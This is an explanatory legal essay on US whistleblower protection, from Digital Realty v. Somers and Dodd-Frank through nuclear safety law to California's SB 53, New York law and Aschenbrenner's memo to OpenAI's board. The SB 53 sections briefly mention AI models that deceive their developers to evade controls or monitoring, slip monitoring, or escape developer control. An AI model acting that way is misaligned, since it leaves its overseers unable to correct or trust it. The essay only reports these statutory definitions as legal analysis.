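Paul Somers was a vice president at Digital Realty, which owns and develops data centers, from 2010 to 2014. Midpage's *Paul Somers v. Digital Realty Trust, Inc* summarizes his allegation that the company fired him after he reported possible securities violations to senior management. He had not reported them to the SEC. He also did not file a complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days of losing his job, which ended any claim under Section 806 and left Dodd-Frank as his remaining federal whistleblower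 claim.

The company asked the trial judge in California to dismiss the Dodd-Frank claim because Somers was not a whistleblower under the statute's definition. The judge refused, relying on the SEC's rule, and allowed an immediate appeal on the point. In 2017 a Ninth Circuit panel sided with Somers. The Constitutional Law Reporter (2018) quotes Judge Mary Schroeder's view that the SEC's rule matched Congress's "overall purpose" of protecting employees who report internally as well as those who go to the government. Schroeder thought the company's reading would narrow the disclosures clause to the point of absurdity. Judge John Owens dissented, finding the definition clear.

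The Supreme Court reversed without dissent on February 21, 2018. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote the opinion, as she had in *Lawson*, which widened Section 806.

Ginsburg started from the rule that courts follow a statute's definition of a term even if the word ordinarily means something else. Congress had stated that these definitions apply throughout the section, which includes the anti-retaliation provision. Somers had given the SEC no information before he lost his job, so he was not a whistleblower when the alleged retaliation happened.

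The opinion then follows Elrod in treating who is protected separately from what conduct is protected, so an employee must both meet the definition of a whistleblower and have done one of the listed acts. Ginsburg found support in another part of Dodd-Frank, which protects employees who report violations of consumer finance law even if they have not contacted a government agency. Courts presume that Congress intended the difference when it includes a condition in one part of a law and omits it from another.

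The Court next considered the statute's purpose. A Senate committee had written that the program was meant to "motivate people who know of securities law violations to tell the SEC". The program offered stronger protection as well as rewards, since an employee who feared dismissal might stay silent even if offered money. The Court reasoned that it made sense to reserve the better remedies for people who reported to the SEC, as Congress wanted. Sarbanes-Oxley protected internal reports because it had the wider aim of breaking the corporate code of silence.

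Because the text was clear, Ginsburg gave no deference to the SEC's 2011 rule.

### The objections Ginsburg answered

Somers and the federal government, which supported him, argued that this reading left the disclosures clause with almost no effect. Ginsburg responded mainly by pointing to employees who report to both the company and the SEC, like the manager in Elrod's example. If the company knows only about the internal report and fires the employee for it, the employee can sue under the disclosures clause. The clause can also help when the company knows about both reports, because retaliation for either is unlawful and the employee doesn't have to prove which one provoked the firing.

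The government replied that few people report both internally and to the SEC. Ginsburg pointed out that about 80% of those who received SEC awards in fiscal year 2016 had reported internally before going to the SEC. The figure answers the narrow question of whether the clause protects anyone, since it shows that some people do report both ways. It cannot show how many employees report only internally, because everyone who wins an award has told the SEC.

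Ginsburg acknowledged that some auditors and lawyers must report internally before going to the SEC. She answered that Dodd-Frank protects them as soon as they also inform the SEC, and that Congress may have thought Sarbanes-Oxley adequate until then. Dodd-Frank therefore does not cover retaliation that happens before they inform the SEC, which is the gap the Second Circuit had identified. Most of these professionals can still bring a claim under Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley, but with a shorter deadline and smaller remedies.

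Another objection was that someone who only testifies in an SEC investigation, and has never submitted a tip, might fall outside the definition even though the statute expressly covers testimony. Ginsburg noted that Congress had left the SEC to decide the "manner" in which a person may provide information, and that nothing prevented the agency from counting testimony. The SEC later took a stricter approach.

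The justices agreed on the result but disagreed about using the Senate report to interpret the law. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch, accepted the opinion's reading of the text but did not join the part that used the report to identify the law's purpose. SCOTUSblog quotes his objection that even if most of Congress had read the report and agreed with it, the country is governed by "what Congress enacted rather than by what it intended". Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Stephen Breyer joined Ginsburg's opinion in full. According to the Federalist Society, Sotomayor wrote separately, joined by Breyer, to disagree with Thomas about whether such a report is a proper source. She thought a reliable committee report can confirm a reading that the text already supports.

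That dispute made no difference to Somers. The Ninth Circuit's one-sentence order in *Paul Somers v. Digital Realty Trust Inc* (2018), issued that April, reversed the trial judge and sent the case back.

Digital Realty also defeated the Dodd-Frank claim of an employee who had reported to his company's directors. Sanford Wadler, the general counsel of Bio-Rad, told the board's audit committee that he suspected bribery, and the company later fired him. A jury awarded him damages under both Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit threw out the Dodd-Frank part of the verdict because he had not reported to the SEC before the firing. It sent his Section 806 claim back to the trial court because of a mistake in the jury instructions.

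### Section 806 still covers internal reports

*Digital Realty* made protection depend on a direct report to the SEC under Dodd-Frank, but not under Sarbanes-Oxley. The Court interpreted a definition that Congress wrote for one section of Dodd-Frank. Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley does not use that definition, and its prohibition protects "an employee" without using the word "whistleblower". The copy of Section 806 in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, published by OSHA, the Labor Department agency that receives these complaints, still lists a supervisor and other people inside the company among the recipients of protected reports. Some accounts describe the ruling too broadly, including a wiki article titled *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, which says the Court required a direct report to the SEC under both laws.

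Ginsburg's reasoning depends on Section 806 continuing to protect internal reports, because she relied partly on that protection to answer the claim that the ruling would leave employees exposed. Dodd-Frank also states that its whistleblower section does not reduce a whistleblower's rights under any other federal or state law.

An employee of a listed company who is fired after telling a manager about securities fraud, and who wrongly believes that only reports to the SEC are protected, may miss the 180-day deadline and lose a good Section 806 claim. Somers lost his Section 806 claim because he missed that deadline, not because of the Supreme Court's decision.

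Whistleblowers' advocates disagree about how much damage the ruling did. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, calls it "particularly devastating". *Supreme Court Whistleblower Decision Not a Game Changer*, by Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents whistleblowers, acknowledges a loss but describes Section 806 as a potent remedy. The firm's view is more convincing for employees of listed companies who act quickly, but the center's description fits those who miss the deadline, as Somers did.

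### What an employee must do now

The SEC rewrote its definition to match the ruling in September 2020 and published the change that November in SEC's *Whistleblower Program Rules* (2020). The current text of Rule 21F-2, as FindLaw reproduces it, sets these conditions for protection from retaliation:

- The employee must give the SEC information in writing about a possible violation of the federal securities laws.
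- The employee must reasonably believe that the information relates to such a violation.
- The written report must come before the retaliation for which the employee seeks a remedy.
- The act that provoked the retaliation must be one of those the statute lists, and it must relate to the subject of the written report.

The SEC added the writing requirement itself. Proskauer's *SEC Amends Whistleblower Program Rules* notes that the Court had required only a report to the agency and that the final rule "went one step further". Two of the five commissioners dissented from the amendments. One of them, Caroline Crenshaw, objected that the agency would "fail to do all we can to protect those who cooperate" with its examinations and investigations, in a statement quoted in Covington's *The SEC Tweaks Its Booming Whistleblower Program* (2020). She was concerned about people who only talk to SEC staff.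 An employee who answers an examiner's questions in a meeting does not qualify under the rule until some of that information is in writing.

The SEC's rule requires only "information in writing" and states that an employee seeking protection from retaliation need not follow the procedures for claiming an award, so an email to an SEC investigator could be enough. Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Enhances Whistleblower Program* (2020) gives two routes, the portal on the SEC's website and the agency's paper form. Either is the safer choice because it creates a dated record, and an employee who wants an award must file the form anyway, within 30 days of first giving the agency the information or of learning about the requirement.

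Timing decided most of the cases described above. Asadi and Somers did not go to the SEC before they lost their jobs, and Berman went six months afterwards, so each would fail under the present rule. An employee can still report internally first. One who tells a manager in March and writes to the SEC in April is protected from April on against retaliation for the March report. SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024), a page of staff guidance, says employees can go to the agency before, after, or at the same time as they report internally.

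Dodd-Frank does not cover retaliation that happens before the employee reports to the SEC. If the company demotes the employee in late March and fires them in May, a written report to the SEC in April supports a Dodd-Frank claim over the firing but not over the demotion. Section 806 could still cover both. The table below assumes that the company is listed, that the employee reasonably believes someone has broken the securities laws, and that the company fired the employee because of their reports.

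| What the employee did | Section 806 | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Told a supervisor only | Protected | Not protected |
| Telephoned the SEC and put nothing in writing | Protected | Not protected under the 2020 rule |
| Wrote to the SEC before the firing | Protected | Protected |
| Told a supervisor, then wrote to the SEC before the firing | Protected for both reports | Protected for both reports |
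| Told a supervisor, and wrote to the SEC only after the firing | Protected for the report to the supervisor | Not protected against the firing |
| Wrote to the SEC and told an outside director before the firing | Protected for the report to the SEC, unsettled for the report to the director | Protected for the report to the SEC, unsettled for the report to the director |

Parts of the 2020 rule may be open to challenge. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, so judges now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. The writing requirement should survive because Congress expressly let the SEC choose the manner of reporting. The requirement of a related subject has weaker support, because the statute requires a link to the employee's original information when it covers testimony and assistance, but its disclosures clause contains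 no such words. An employee who wrote to the SEC about one fraud, and whom the company then fired for reporting a different one to a supervisor, could argue that the rule requires more than the statute does. Employees can avoid relying on that uncertain argument by also reporting the second fraud to the SEC in writing.

### Reporting to both the SEC and a director

The researcher could gain Dodd-Frank protection against the developer by sending the SEC a written account of the missing test result and explaining how the omission misled investors. If the company then fired the researcher for doing so, the first clause of the statute would apply and the committee chair's position would not matter.

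If the company knew only about the letter to the chair, the researcher would have to rely on the disclosures clause, which covers disclosures that other laws require or protect and has no list of recipients of its own. For an internal report, the usual source of protection is Section 806, which again raises the question of whether an outside director is a person "working for the employer." A report to the SEC makes the researcher a whistleblower, but it does not make the letter to the chair a protected disclosure.

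An accountant who writes to an audit committee is in a somewhat better position under Dodd-Frank than the researcher, who wrote to a safety committee. The disclosures clause specifically cites the part of the Securities Exchange Act that requires listed companies' audit committees to have procedures for complaints about accounting and auditing. An employee who has already written to the SEC can argue that a complaint made through those procedures is a disclosure the securities laws protect, regardless of who the committee members work for. The company would answer that this part of the Act creates a procedure but no protection.

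The SEC's duty of confidentiality makes retaliation harder to prove. The agency generally may not reveal information that could identify a whistleblower, unless it must disclose that information to a defendant in a public proceeding. This makes retaliation less likely, because the company may never learn about the report. But if the company retaliates without knowing about the report, the employee may struggle to show that the report was the reason. The disclosures clause solves that problem only when the employee's internal report was itself protected.

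### Employees of private companies

Section 806 seldom covers private companies, but Dodd-Frank's prohibition begins "No employer may" and does not require the employer to be listed. The information reported must relate to a violation of the securities laws, which private companies can also commit. A startup that sells shares to venture capital funds is selling securities, so the federal rules against fraud apply to the sale even though the public cannot buy the stock.

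An employee of NS8, a privately held company that sold fraud-prevention software, raised concerns that the company was overstating its number of paying customers. According to the SEC, the chief executive, Adam Rogas, limited the employee's access to the company's systems in August 2019 to keep him from communicating with the agency, and then fired him. In December 2022, the SEC added charges of retaliation and of impeding a report to its existing suit against Rogas. It also acted against a co-founder, David Hansen, who had removed the employee's access to the systems. After that access was removed, someone used the passwords saved on the employee's work laptop to open his personal email and other accounts.

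That case also involved Rule 21F-17, which bars anyone from impeding communication with the SEC about a possible violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. In 2023 the SEC applied the rule to another private company, Monolith Resources, over the terms of its separation agreements. Only the SEC, not an employee, can bring a case under this rule. The agency uses it far more often than its power to punish retaliation. Its staff's list, last reviewed in April 2025, includes more than 30 actions over attempts to impede reports and five over retaliation. An employee who loses a job for reporting will therefore probably have to bring a retaliation claim without the SEC's help.

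Dodd-Frank may be the only federal securities law that gives employees of a private AI developer a retaliation claim. Suppose the invented developer is private and sent its safety report to investors during a funding round. The researcher could reasonably think those investors would want to know about the missing result, and could write to the SEC about it. An internal report adds less protection than it would at a listed company, because a letter to a manager may not be a disclosure that Sarbanes-Oxley protects unless the developer counts as a contractor under *Lawson*. If the company fired the researcher for the letter and did not know about the SEC report, even the disclosures clause might not apply. An employee of a private company has the safest claim when the employer plainly knew about the report to the SEC.

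### Whether employees now bypass their companies

*Digital Realty* discourages employees from reporting internally and then waiting to see what happens. But an employee who reports to the company and the SEC on the same day is at least as well protected as one who tells only the SEC. Those who report internally first can keep the date of that report for a reward claim if they go to the SEC within 120 days, and at a listed company Section 806 also covers the internal report from the start. Many commentators expected the ruling to hurt companies' own reporting channels. Woodruff Sawyer, an insurance broker, overstated the legal incentive when it argued that employees who feared retaliation had no good reason to try those channels before the SEC.

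The SEC's annual reports for fiscal years 2017 to 2021 give some idea of what employees did. Each year, roughly 75% to 85% of the insiders who received awards had first raised their concerns at the company or knew that their superiors were already aware of them. Ginsburg had cited 80% for 2016. If many employees had begun going to the SEC without first reporting internally, one might expect that share to have fallen sharply.

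Any drop in internal reporting after *Digital Realty* would take years to appear in the award figures, because an investigation, an enforcement case and an award decision all come between a tip and a payment. Many people who received awards in 2019 or 2020 had made their reports before the ruling. Award recipients are also a small and unusual group, whose information was good enough to produce more than $1 million in sanctions. The figures are better evidence that serious whistleblowers usually try the company first than of the ruling's effect.

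The number of tips is a more immediate measure but no easier to interpret. The SEC received about 4,500 in fiscal year 2017, 5,300 in 2018 and 5,200 in 2019. The ruling came almost five months into fiscal 2018. Tips rose that year, as predicted, but fell slightly the next. They then climbed to more than 12,000 in 2021. By then the pandemic had sent office workers home and the SEC had announced several very large awards, and either could have had more effect than a three-year-old court decision. The totals also include tips from investors, competitors and members of the public, whom the ruling did not affect.

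A better way to measure the effect is to compare states whose appeals courts had disagreed before the ruling. In Texas the law barely changed in 2018, because the Fifth Circuit had required a report to the SEC for protection since *Asadi* in 2013. In New York and California, employees lost a protection that their appeals courts had recognized. If the ruling led employees to report to the SEC instead of to their companies, internal complaints about accounting and securities should have fallen after February 2018 in New York and California compared with Texas, and employees' tips to the SEC should have risen. The SEC's national totals are not enough to test this, which would require company hotline records sorted by state and subject.

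## Reporting a danger that is not a securities violation

Section 806 and Dodd-Frank apply when an employee reports fraud or a breach of the securities laws. But a company can endanger the public with a product it has described accurately to investors. An employee who reports that danger has to rely on safety statutes and state laws such as California's SB 53, which was written for AI developers and took effect only in January 2026.

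### Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's directors

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo in 2023 in which he called the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing key research secrets or model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. He showed it to some colleagues and senior managers, who mostly said it was helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

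By his account, the board then pressed management about security, and within days he learned that management was very unhappy with him. Human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says the company told him that the earlier warning was why it was firing him instead of warning him again.

OpenAI told employees that it had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. He says the leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, which he calls normal practice at the time. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He says it also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation.

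The company denies that he lost his job because of the memo. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) quotes a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, as saying that his concerns "did not lead to his separation". NDTV reports that the denial expressly covered the issues he had raised with the directors.

The accounts also differ on which incident led Aschenbrenner to write to the board. The Star's article, originally from the New York Times, links the memo to a breach in early 2023, when a hacker read employees' discussions on an internal forum. According to CryptoSlate, OpenAI replied that it had dealt with that breach and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. But Aschenbrenner describes an incident that happened while he worked there, and a note on Patel's transcript says that an item once linked there was not the incident he meant. OpenAI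 and Aschenbrenner may be talking about different events.

Even if Aschenbrenner's account is entirely right, federal law gave him little protection. OpenAI was a private company, and a memo about espionage did not describe any of the six violations in Section 806. Dodd-Frank protected only employees who reported to the SEC, and California's SB 53 would not take effect for almost two years. A federal statute would have protected a nuclear plant inspector who warned an employer about a safety violation, but only because Congress had settled a dispute between the courts over whether such internal warnings were covered.

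### How safety laws came to cover internal reports

In 1978 Congress added a section on retaliation to the Energy Reorganization Act, which governs nuclear safety regulation. The section protected employees who started, testified in or assisted in a "proceeding" under the nuclear safety laws, or who took part in "any other action to carry out the purposes" of those laws. Congress did not specify whether reporting to a supervisor counted as such an action.

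Charles Atchison inspected welds at the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas for Brown & Root, the main contractor. His job was to report any work that did not meet specifications. In 1982 he filed reports on defective welds, some of them outside his own area, and drafted another questioning other inspectors' qualifications. A superior wrote that Atchison "refuses to limit his scope of responsibility", and the company fired him. An administrative law judge found that he had lied on his job application and that nothing he said could be believed without other evidence. She also found that he had filed the reports in good faith and that the company's reasons for firing him were pretexts. The Secretary of Labor agreed that the law protected him.

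The Fifth Circuit overturned that decision in *Brown & Root, Inc. v. Donovan* (1984). It read "any other action" in light of the words before it, which all concerned formal proceedings, and held that an employee must have had some contact with a government body. It reasoned that Congress had made corporate officers responsible for reporting safety violations and had protected employees who went to the government in case the officers did not. The judges also worried that the Secretary's reading would protect every internal safety report. Since almost every decision at a nuclear company affects plant safety, a company could then not discipline an engineer or architect over any disagreement about such a decision.

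James Wells had a similar job at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas. The day he reported safety problems in June 1983, his employer told him he was fired, but then reversed the decision. After he made another report that August, the company gave him 48 hours to document his qualifications and fired him when he couldn't. He produced the papers within two weeks, but the company refused to rehire him. It had also had trouble verifying the backgrounds of other employees in similar jobs, but had not fired them.

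The Tenth Circuit ruled for Wells in *Kansas Gas & Electric Company v. Brock* (1985). Federal rules required the plant to have internal inspectors, who served as the "eyes and ears" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission because the Commission's own staff could not always be on site. The court accepted that an inspector's report to a superior was part of enforcing the law and called the opposite reading "hyper-technical".

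The two courts drew opposite conclusions from a 1977 amendment to the mine safety law. A year before it protected nuclear workers, Congress had explicitly extended that law to complaints made to a mine's operator. The Fifth Circuit took this to suggest that Congress knew how to protect internal reports and had chosen not to in the nuclear law. The Tenth Circuit noted that courts had already protected miners' internal complaints under the older wording, and that a Senate committee had endorsed those decisions when Congress amended the law. On this view, the amendment only made explicit a protection that Congress had always intended.

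The Fifth Circuit had the stronger argument about the wording, but its rule worked badly in practice. Under that rule, a company could fire inspectors for reporting to their superiors, as the regulations required, if they had not yet spoken to the government. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Kansas case, *Kansas Gas and Elec. Co. v. Brock* (1986), though three justices dissented from the refusal.

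Congress ended the dispute in October 1992 by protecting any employee who "notified his employer of an alleged violation" of the nuclear safety laws. It also protected employees who refused to take part in an unlawful practice after pointing it out to the employer. The Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992) states that the change rejected the Fifth Circuit's position but left the question open under other statutes. According to a 2009 Department of Labor page, every appeals court that had considered the issue, except the Fifth Circuit, agreed that those statutes protected internal complaints too.

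Newer safety statutes usually name the employer as a recipient of protected reports. Under OSHA's *Moving Ahead for Progress in the 21st Century Act (MAP-21)*, employees of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealerships can report a defect to "the employer or the Secretary of Transportation". The laws on consumer products, airlines and pipelines also cover reports to the employer. This wording avoids most of the difficulty that Section 806 creates for a letter to an outside director.

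The statutes differ on whether a report must allege a violation. OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)* requires an alleged violation, while the motor vehicle law covers reports of a "defect", which can be dangerous even if the car meets every standard. An AI company that supplies driving software to a carmaker might count as a parts supplier. Otherwise, these laws do not protect someone who warns a developer about its model.

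### California's general law and the public-policy claim

Section 1102.5 has protected reports to managers since January 2014, so that protection was in force when Aschenbrenner wrote his memo. He would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the memo disclosed a violation of a law or regulation. Hacking into a company is a crime, and the section does not expressly require the lawbreaker to be the employer, so a report of an actual break-in might qualify. A warning that defenses are too weak is harder to fit under the section, because no statute at the time plainly required an AI company to protect its model weights from foreign spies.

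Aschenbrenner did not tell Patel which board members received the memo. Until November 2023 the board had several OpenAI executives on it, including Ilya Sutskever, who co-led Aschenbrenner's team. A memo to Sutskever would have reached someone with clear authority over Aschenbrenner. If Aschenbrenner wrote only to outside directors, he would have faced the same difficulty as the hypothetical researcher who wrote to the chair of a board's safety committee.

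California judges also recognize a claim for dismissals that violate public policy, but it does not cover every internal report. Daniel Foley told an executive at Interactive Data that the FBI was investigating Foley's new supervisor for embezzling from a former employer, and the company later fired Foley. In *Foley v. Interactive Data* (1988), the state's Supreme Court rejected his public-policy claim because the information served only the company's private interest in knowing whom it employed. The supervisor later pleaded guilty, but that did not change the court's conclusion.

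Richard Green inspected aircraft parts at Ralee Engineering. He complained to managers and the president that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection, but he never contacted a government agency. He sued after losing his job, and in *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998) the court let his claim go ahead because federal regulations required such parts to pass inspection, and those regulations carried out a statute meant to keep the flying public safe. An employee can therefore bring the public-policy claim after reporting a danger only within the company, and the policy can come from a regulation as well as a statute.

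OpenAI could have compared Aschenbrenner's memo with Foley's report, since the secrets he wanted to protect belonged to the company. Aschenbrenner could have answered that foreign theft of powerful AI also threatens the public. But without a statute or regulation on securing model weights, he would have had no equivalent of the inspection rules that helped Green.

Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that the public-policy claim already gives AI employees significant rights without SB 53's demanding conditions. That is true of an employee who can connect the danger to a law written to protect the public, but the claim offers less to one who has found a new kind of danger that no law addresses. SB 53 may have strengthened the claim, because an employee can now cite it as a statement of public policy on catastrophic risk. The act provides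 that its remedies add to those under "all other laws of this state", but Luskin points out that it is unclear whether this includes claims that judges have developed.

### New York's danger standard

An employee who reports a danger has a much simpler claim under New York's Labor Law 740. The law protects employees who disclose an employer's activity, policy or practice that they reasonably believe either breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Until January 2022, private employees outside health care generally had to show an actual violation that also created such a danger. The legislature removed that requirement and extended the law to former employees and many independent contractors.

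The law sets no minimum number of deaths. According to LawAI, a risk of significant harm to even one person can qualify. The danger must still be "specific", and an employee who says only that AI is moving too fast would struggle to meet that requirement. An employee would come much closer by warning that a particular model gives working instructions for a nerve agent and that the company plans to release the model on Monday.

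Before going to a public body, the employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger. A "supervisor" can be anyone in the employer's organization who directs the employee's work or has managerial authority to correct the problem. An outside director arguably belongs to the organization, and a board has power to correct problems, but the company could dispute whether one director's authority is "managerial". The researcher would have a better argument under this definition than under California's phrase "another employee".

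An engineer in a developer's New York office may therefore have protection that a colleague doing the same work in San Francisco lacks. New York has also passed a frontier AI law, but according to the San Francisco Public Press, the state relies on its existing whistleblower law to protect employees who report concerns.

### Which AI employees SB 53 covers

SB 53's main protection for employees is Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code. It forbids a frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations, to retaliate against a "covered employee" for certain reports. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The act defines four kinds of incident:

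- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

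The researcher clearly assessed a risk of this kind by testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon. It is less clear whether the definition covers other jobs. LawAI notes that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, because they all help prevent unauthorized access to model weights. A narrow reading could exclude even some members of the safety team. An engineer who improves a model's coding ability and notices by chance that it has begun to evade monitoring might not count as a covered employee.

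### What a covered employee can report

A covered employee can report that a catastrophic risk creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety even if the developer has broken no law. The risk must be that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

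These limits exclude some large dangers. LawAI gives the example of a model that could cause hundreds of deaths through separate events at different times, which might not count as a single incident. A cyberattack that a person directs falls outside the definition, whatever its scale. The act also excludes risks from information already public and from lawful federal government activity.

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as "foreseeable and material". The text of Section 1107.1, as FindLaw reproduces it, does not require anyone to have been hurt, so the researcher can report the test result before the model's release. The San Francisco Public Press says that the act does not protect employees who report a problem before harm occurs, and it lists the critical safety incidents as the problems they can report. But the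 act uses those incidents to define who is a covered employee.

Covered employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself, and these reports don't have to meet the catastrophic-risk threshold. Other employees can report the same violations under Section 1102.5, which SB 53 expressly preserves for them. The act turned several of the industry's voluntary promises into legal duties, so employees can report a company for breaking them. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before releasing it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good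 faith.

The researcher's letter therefore fits California law much better than federal law. Omitting the test result from the published safety report may violate SB 53, and the researcher does not have to connect the omission to investors. The same facts may also describe a catastrophic risk. The researcher needed only reasonable cause to believe that the published report broke the law, even if the developer later shows that it omitted the result in good faith.

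The table below shows how the state laws treat different reports, assuming the employee works in the state whose law applies, tells their own manager, and reasonably believes what they report.

| What the employee reports | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | New York Labor Law 740 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has published a misleading statement about a catastrophic risk | Protected | Protected if a covered employee | Probably protected |
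| A model could help someone kill thousands with a biological weapon, but the developer has broken no law | Not protected | Protected if a covered employee | Protected |
| A faulty model could kill ten people, but the developer has broken no law | Not protected | Not protected | Protected |
| People could direct a model to shut down hospitals in a cyberattack, but the developer has broken no law | Not protected | Not protected | Protected |

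Aschenbrenner would have had a better claim if SB 53 had been in force when he wrote his memo. He could have argued that he was a covered employee, though he worked on controlling models rather than securing them. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "storage" of a model, so a warning about weak security might qualify if it explained how a thief could use the stolen model to make a weapon. A large frontier developer must also cover in its framework how it secures the weights of unreleased models. If the company's practice fell short of that framework, an employee who reported the shortfall would be reporting a violation. This duty concerns the weights, so the parts of his memo about research secrets would fit less well.

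### Who can receive the report

Section 1107.1 protects reports to four kinds of recipient: the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the covered employee, and another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the issue. Luskin objects that the act does not say whether it means California's Attorney General or the federal one. This should rarely matter in practice, because the federal Attorney General is also a federal authority. Section 806 names members of Congress, but SB 53 uses only the undefined term "federal authority", which LawAI warns may not include them.

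Covered employees can use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. LawAI criticizes SB 53 for not requiring confidentiality when employees report to the state, but the older law that created the hotline provides some. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that officials must keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during the initial review of a call. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill.

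It is less clear whether a report to an outside director is protected. The director is not "another covered employee", so the researcher would have to show that the committee chair is "a person with authority over the covered employee". This wording is more helpful than Section 806's in one respect, because it requires "authority" where the federal law requires "supervisory authority". It does not require the person to be a manager or to work for the company.

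There is a good argument that the full board has such authority, but the argument is much weaker for a single director, so a letter to one director is less likely to be protected than a letter to the full board. The case for a committee chair falls in between and depends on the committee's powers. It is stronger if the board has let its safety committee stop a release or require more testing, because the chair then helps to control the researcher's own work, and much weaker if the committee can only advise the board.

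Another part of SB 53 requires large frontier developers to share anonymous internal reports with their directors every quarter. The researcher could argue that lawmakers wanted directors to hear these warnings and cannot have meant to let a company fire someone for telling a director openly. The company would reply that lawmakers used the word "directors" in that requirement but left it out of the list of recipients. Courts often give weight to such differences in wording, though California's practice of reading labor laws in favor of employees would help the researcher.

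It might also matter whether the chair passes the letter on. Section 806 protects an employee who causes information to reach a listed recipient, but Section 1107.1 uses only the word "disclosing". If the chair forwards the letter to the chief executive, the researcher could argue that the disclosure reached a person with authority, but could not rely on the broader federal wording. The researcher therefore has a strong claim under SB 53 that the subject of the report is covered, but it is uncertain whether the recipient is.

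The act also bars developers from using a contract or policy to prevent covered employees from making reports that Section 1107.1 or Section 1102.5 protects. Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work and sending an equivalent to remote staff, or by giving each covered employee a written notice every year and getting an acknowledgment. Contracts had been a deterrent in the industry. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he gave up equity worth close to $1 million because he would have had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to receive it.

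### Contractors and public disclosure

Section 1107.1 does not protect contractors, consultants or external auditors. A California Legislature committee analysis shows that an earlier draft covered contractors, and an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended protecting them and other third parties. If a developer ends a self-employed tester's contract because the tester reported a dangerous model, the tester has no claim under SB 53.

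An employee of an outside testing firm is in a slightly better position. Section 1102.5 bars the firm from punishing an employee for reporting to the Attorney General that a developer has violated SB 53. It does not stop the developer from cancelling the firm's contract, and fear of losing the client may keep the firm's managers quiet.

SB 53 does not protect public disclosure either, so an employee who goes to journalists, outside researchers or social media is not covered. LawAI notes that the act makes no explicit exception even for imminent danger. The act would not have protected Aschenbrenner for sharing the brainstorming document that OpenAI called a leak, because he sent it to three people outside the company. The directors who received his memo are arguably among the recipients the act covers.

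The case for not protecting public disclosure is stronger than the case for not protecting contractors. A warning about a biological weapons test could reveal how to misuse the model, and nobody can take it back once it is online. An official can read the same warning in private, but this is an adequate substitute only if the official can do something about the danger, which is doubtful if the developer has broken no law.

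### The dispute over SB 53's limits

SB 53 originally covered far more people. In April 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill protected employees generally and set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Lawmakers later lowered the number to 50, which widened the protection. Between September 2 and 5, shortly before passage, they narrowed it to employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. The San Francisco Public Press could not establish who had asked for the change. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details.

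Critics object most strongly to the threshold. Luskin calls the definitions unprecedented in whistleblower law and expects companies to fight over each qualification in court. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk could cause. That overstates the burden, since the employee needs reasonable cause, not proof. But an employee who has found a serious flaw may have no basis for estimating whether it could kill 5 people or 500. LawAI worries that such employees will stay silent, and notes that a risk of 49 deaths falls below the threshold.

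The limit on who can report has a similar effect. People outside the safety team may be the first to see a problem and may not know whether their job makes them covered employees. If they guess wrong and report a danger that breaks no law, Section 1102.5 will not protect them. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, argued that a broad definition protects the public as well as the person reporting.

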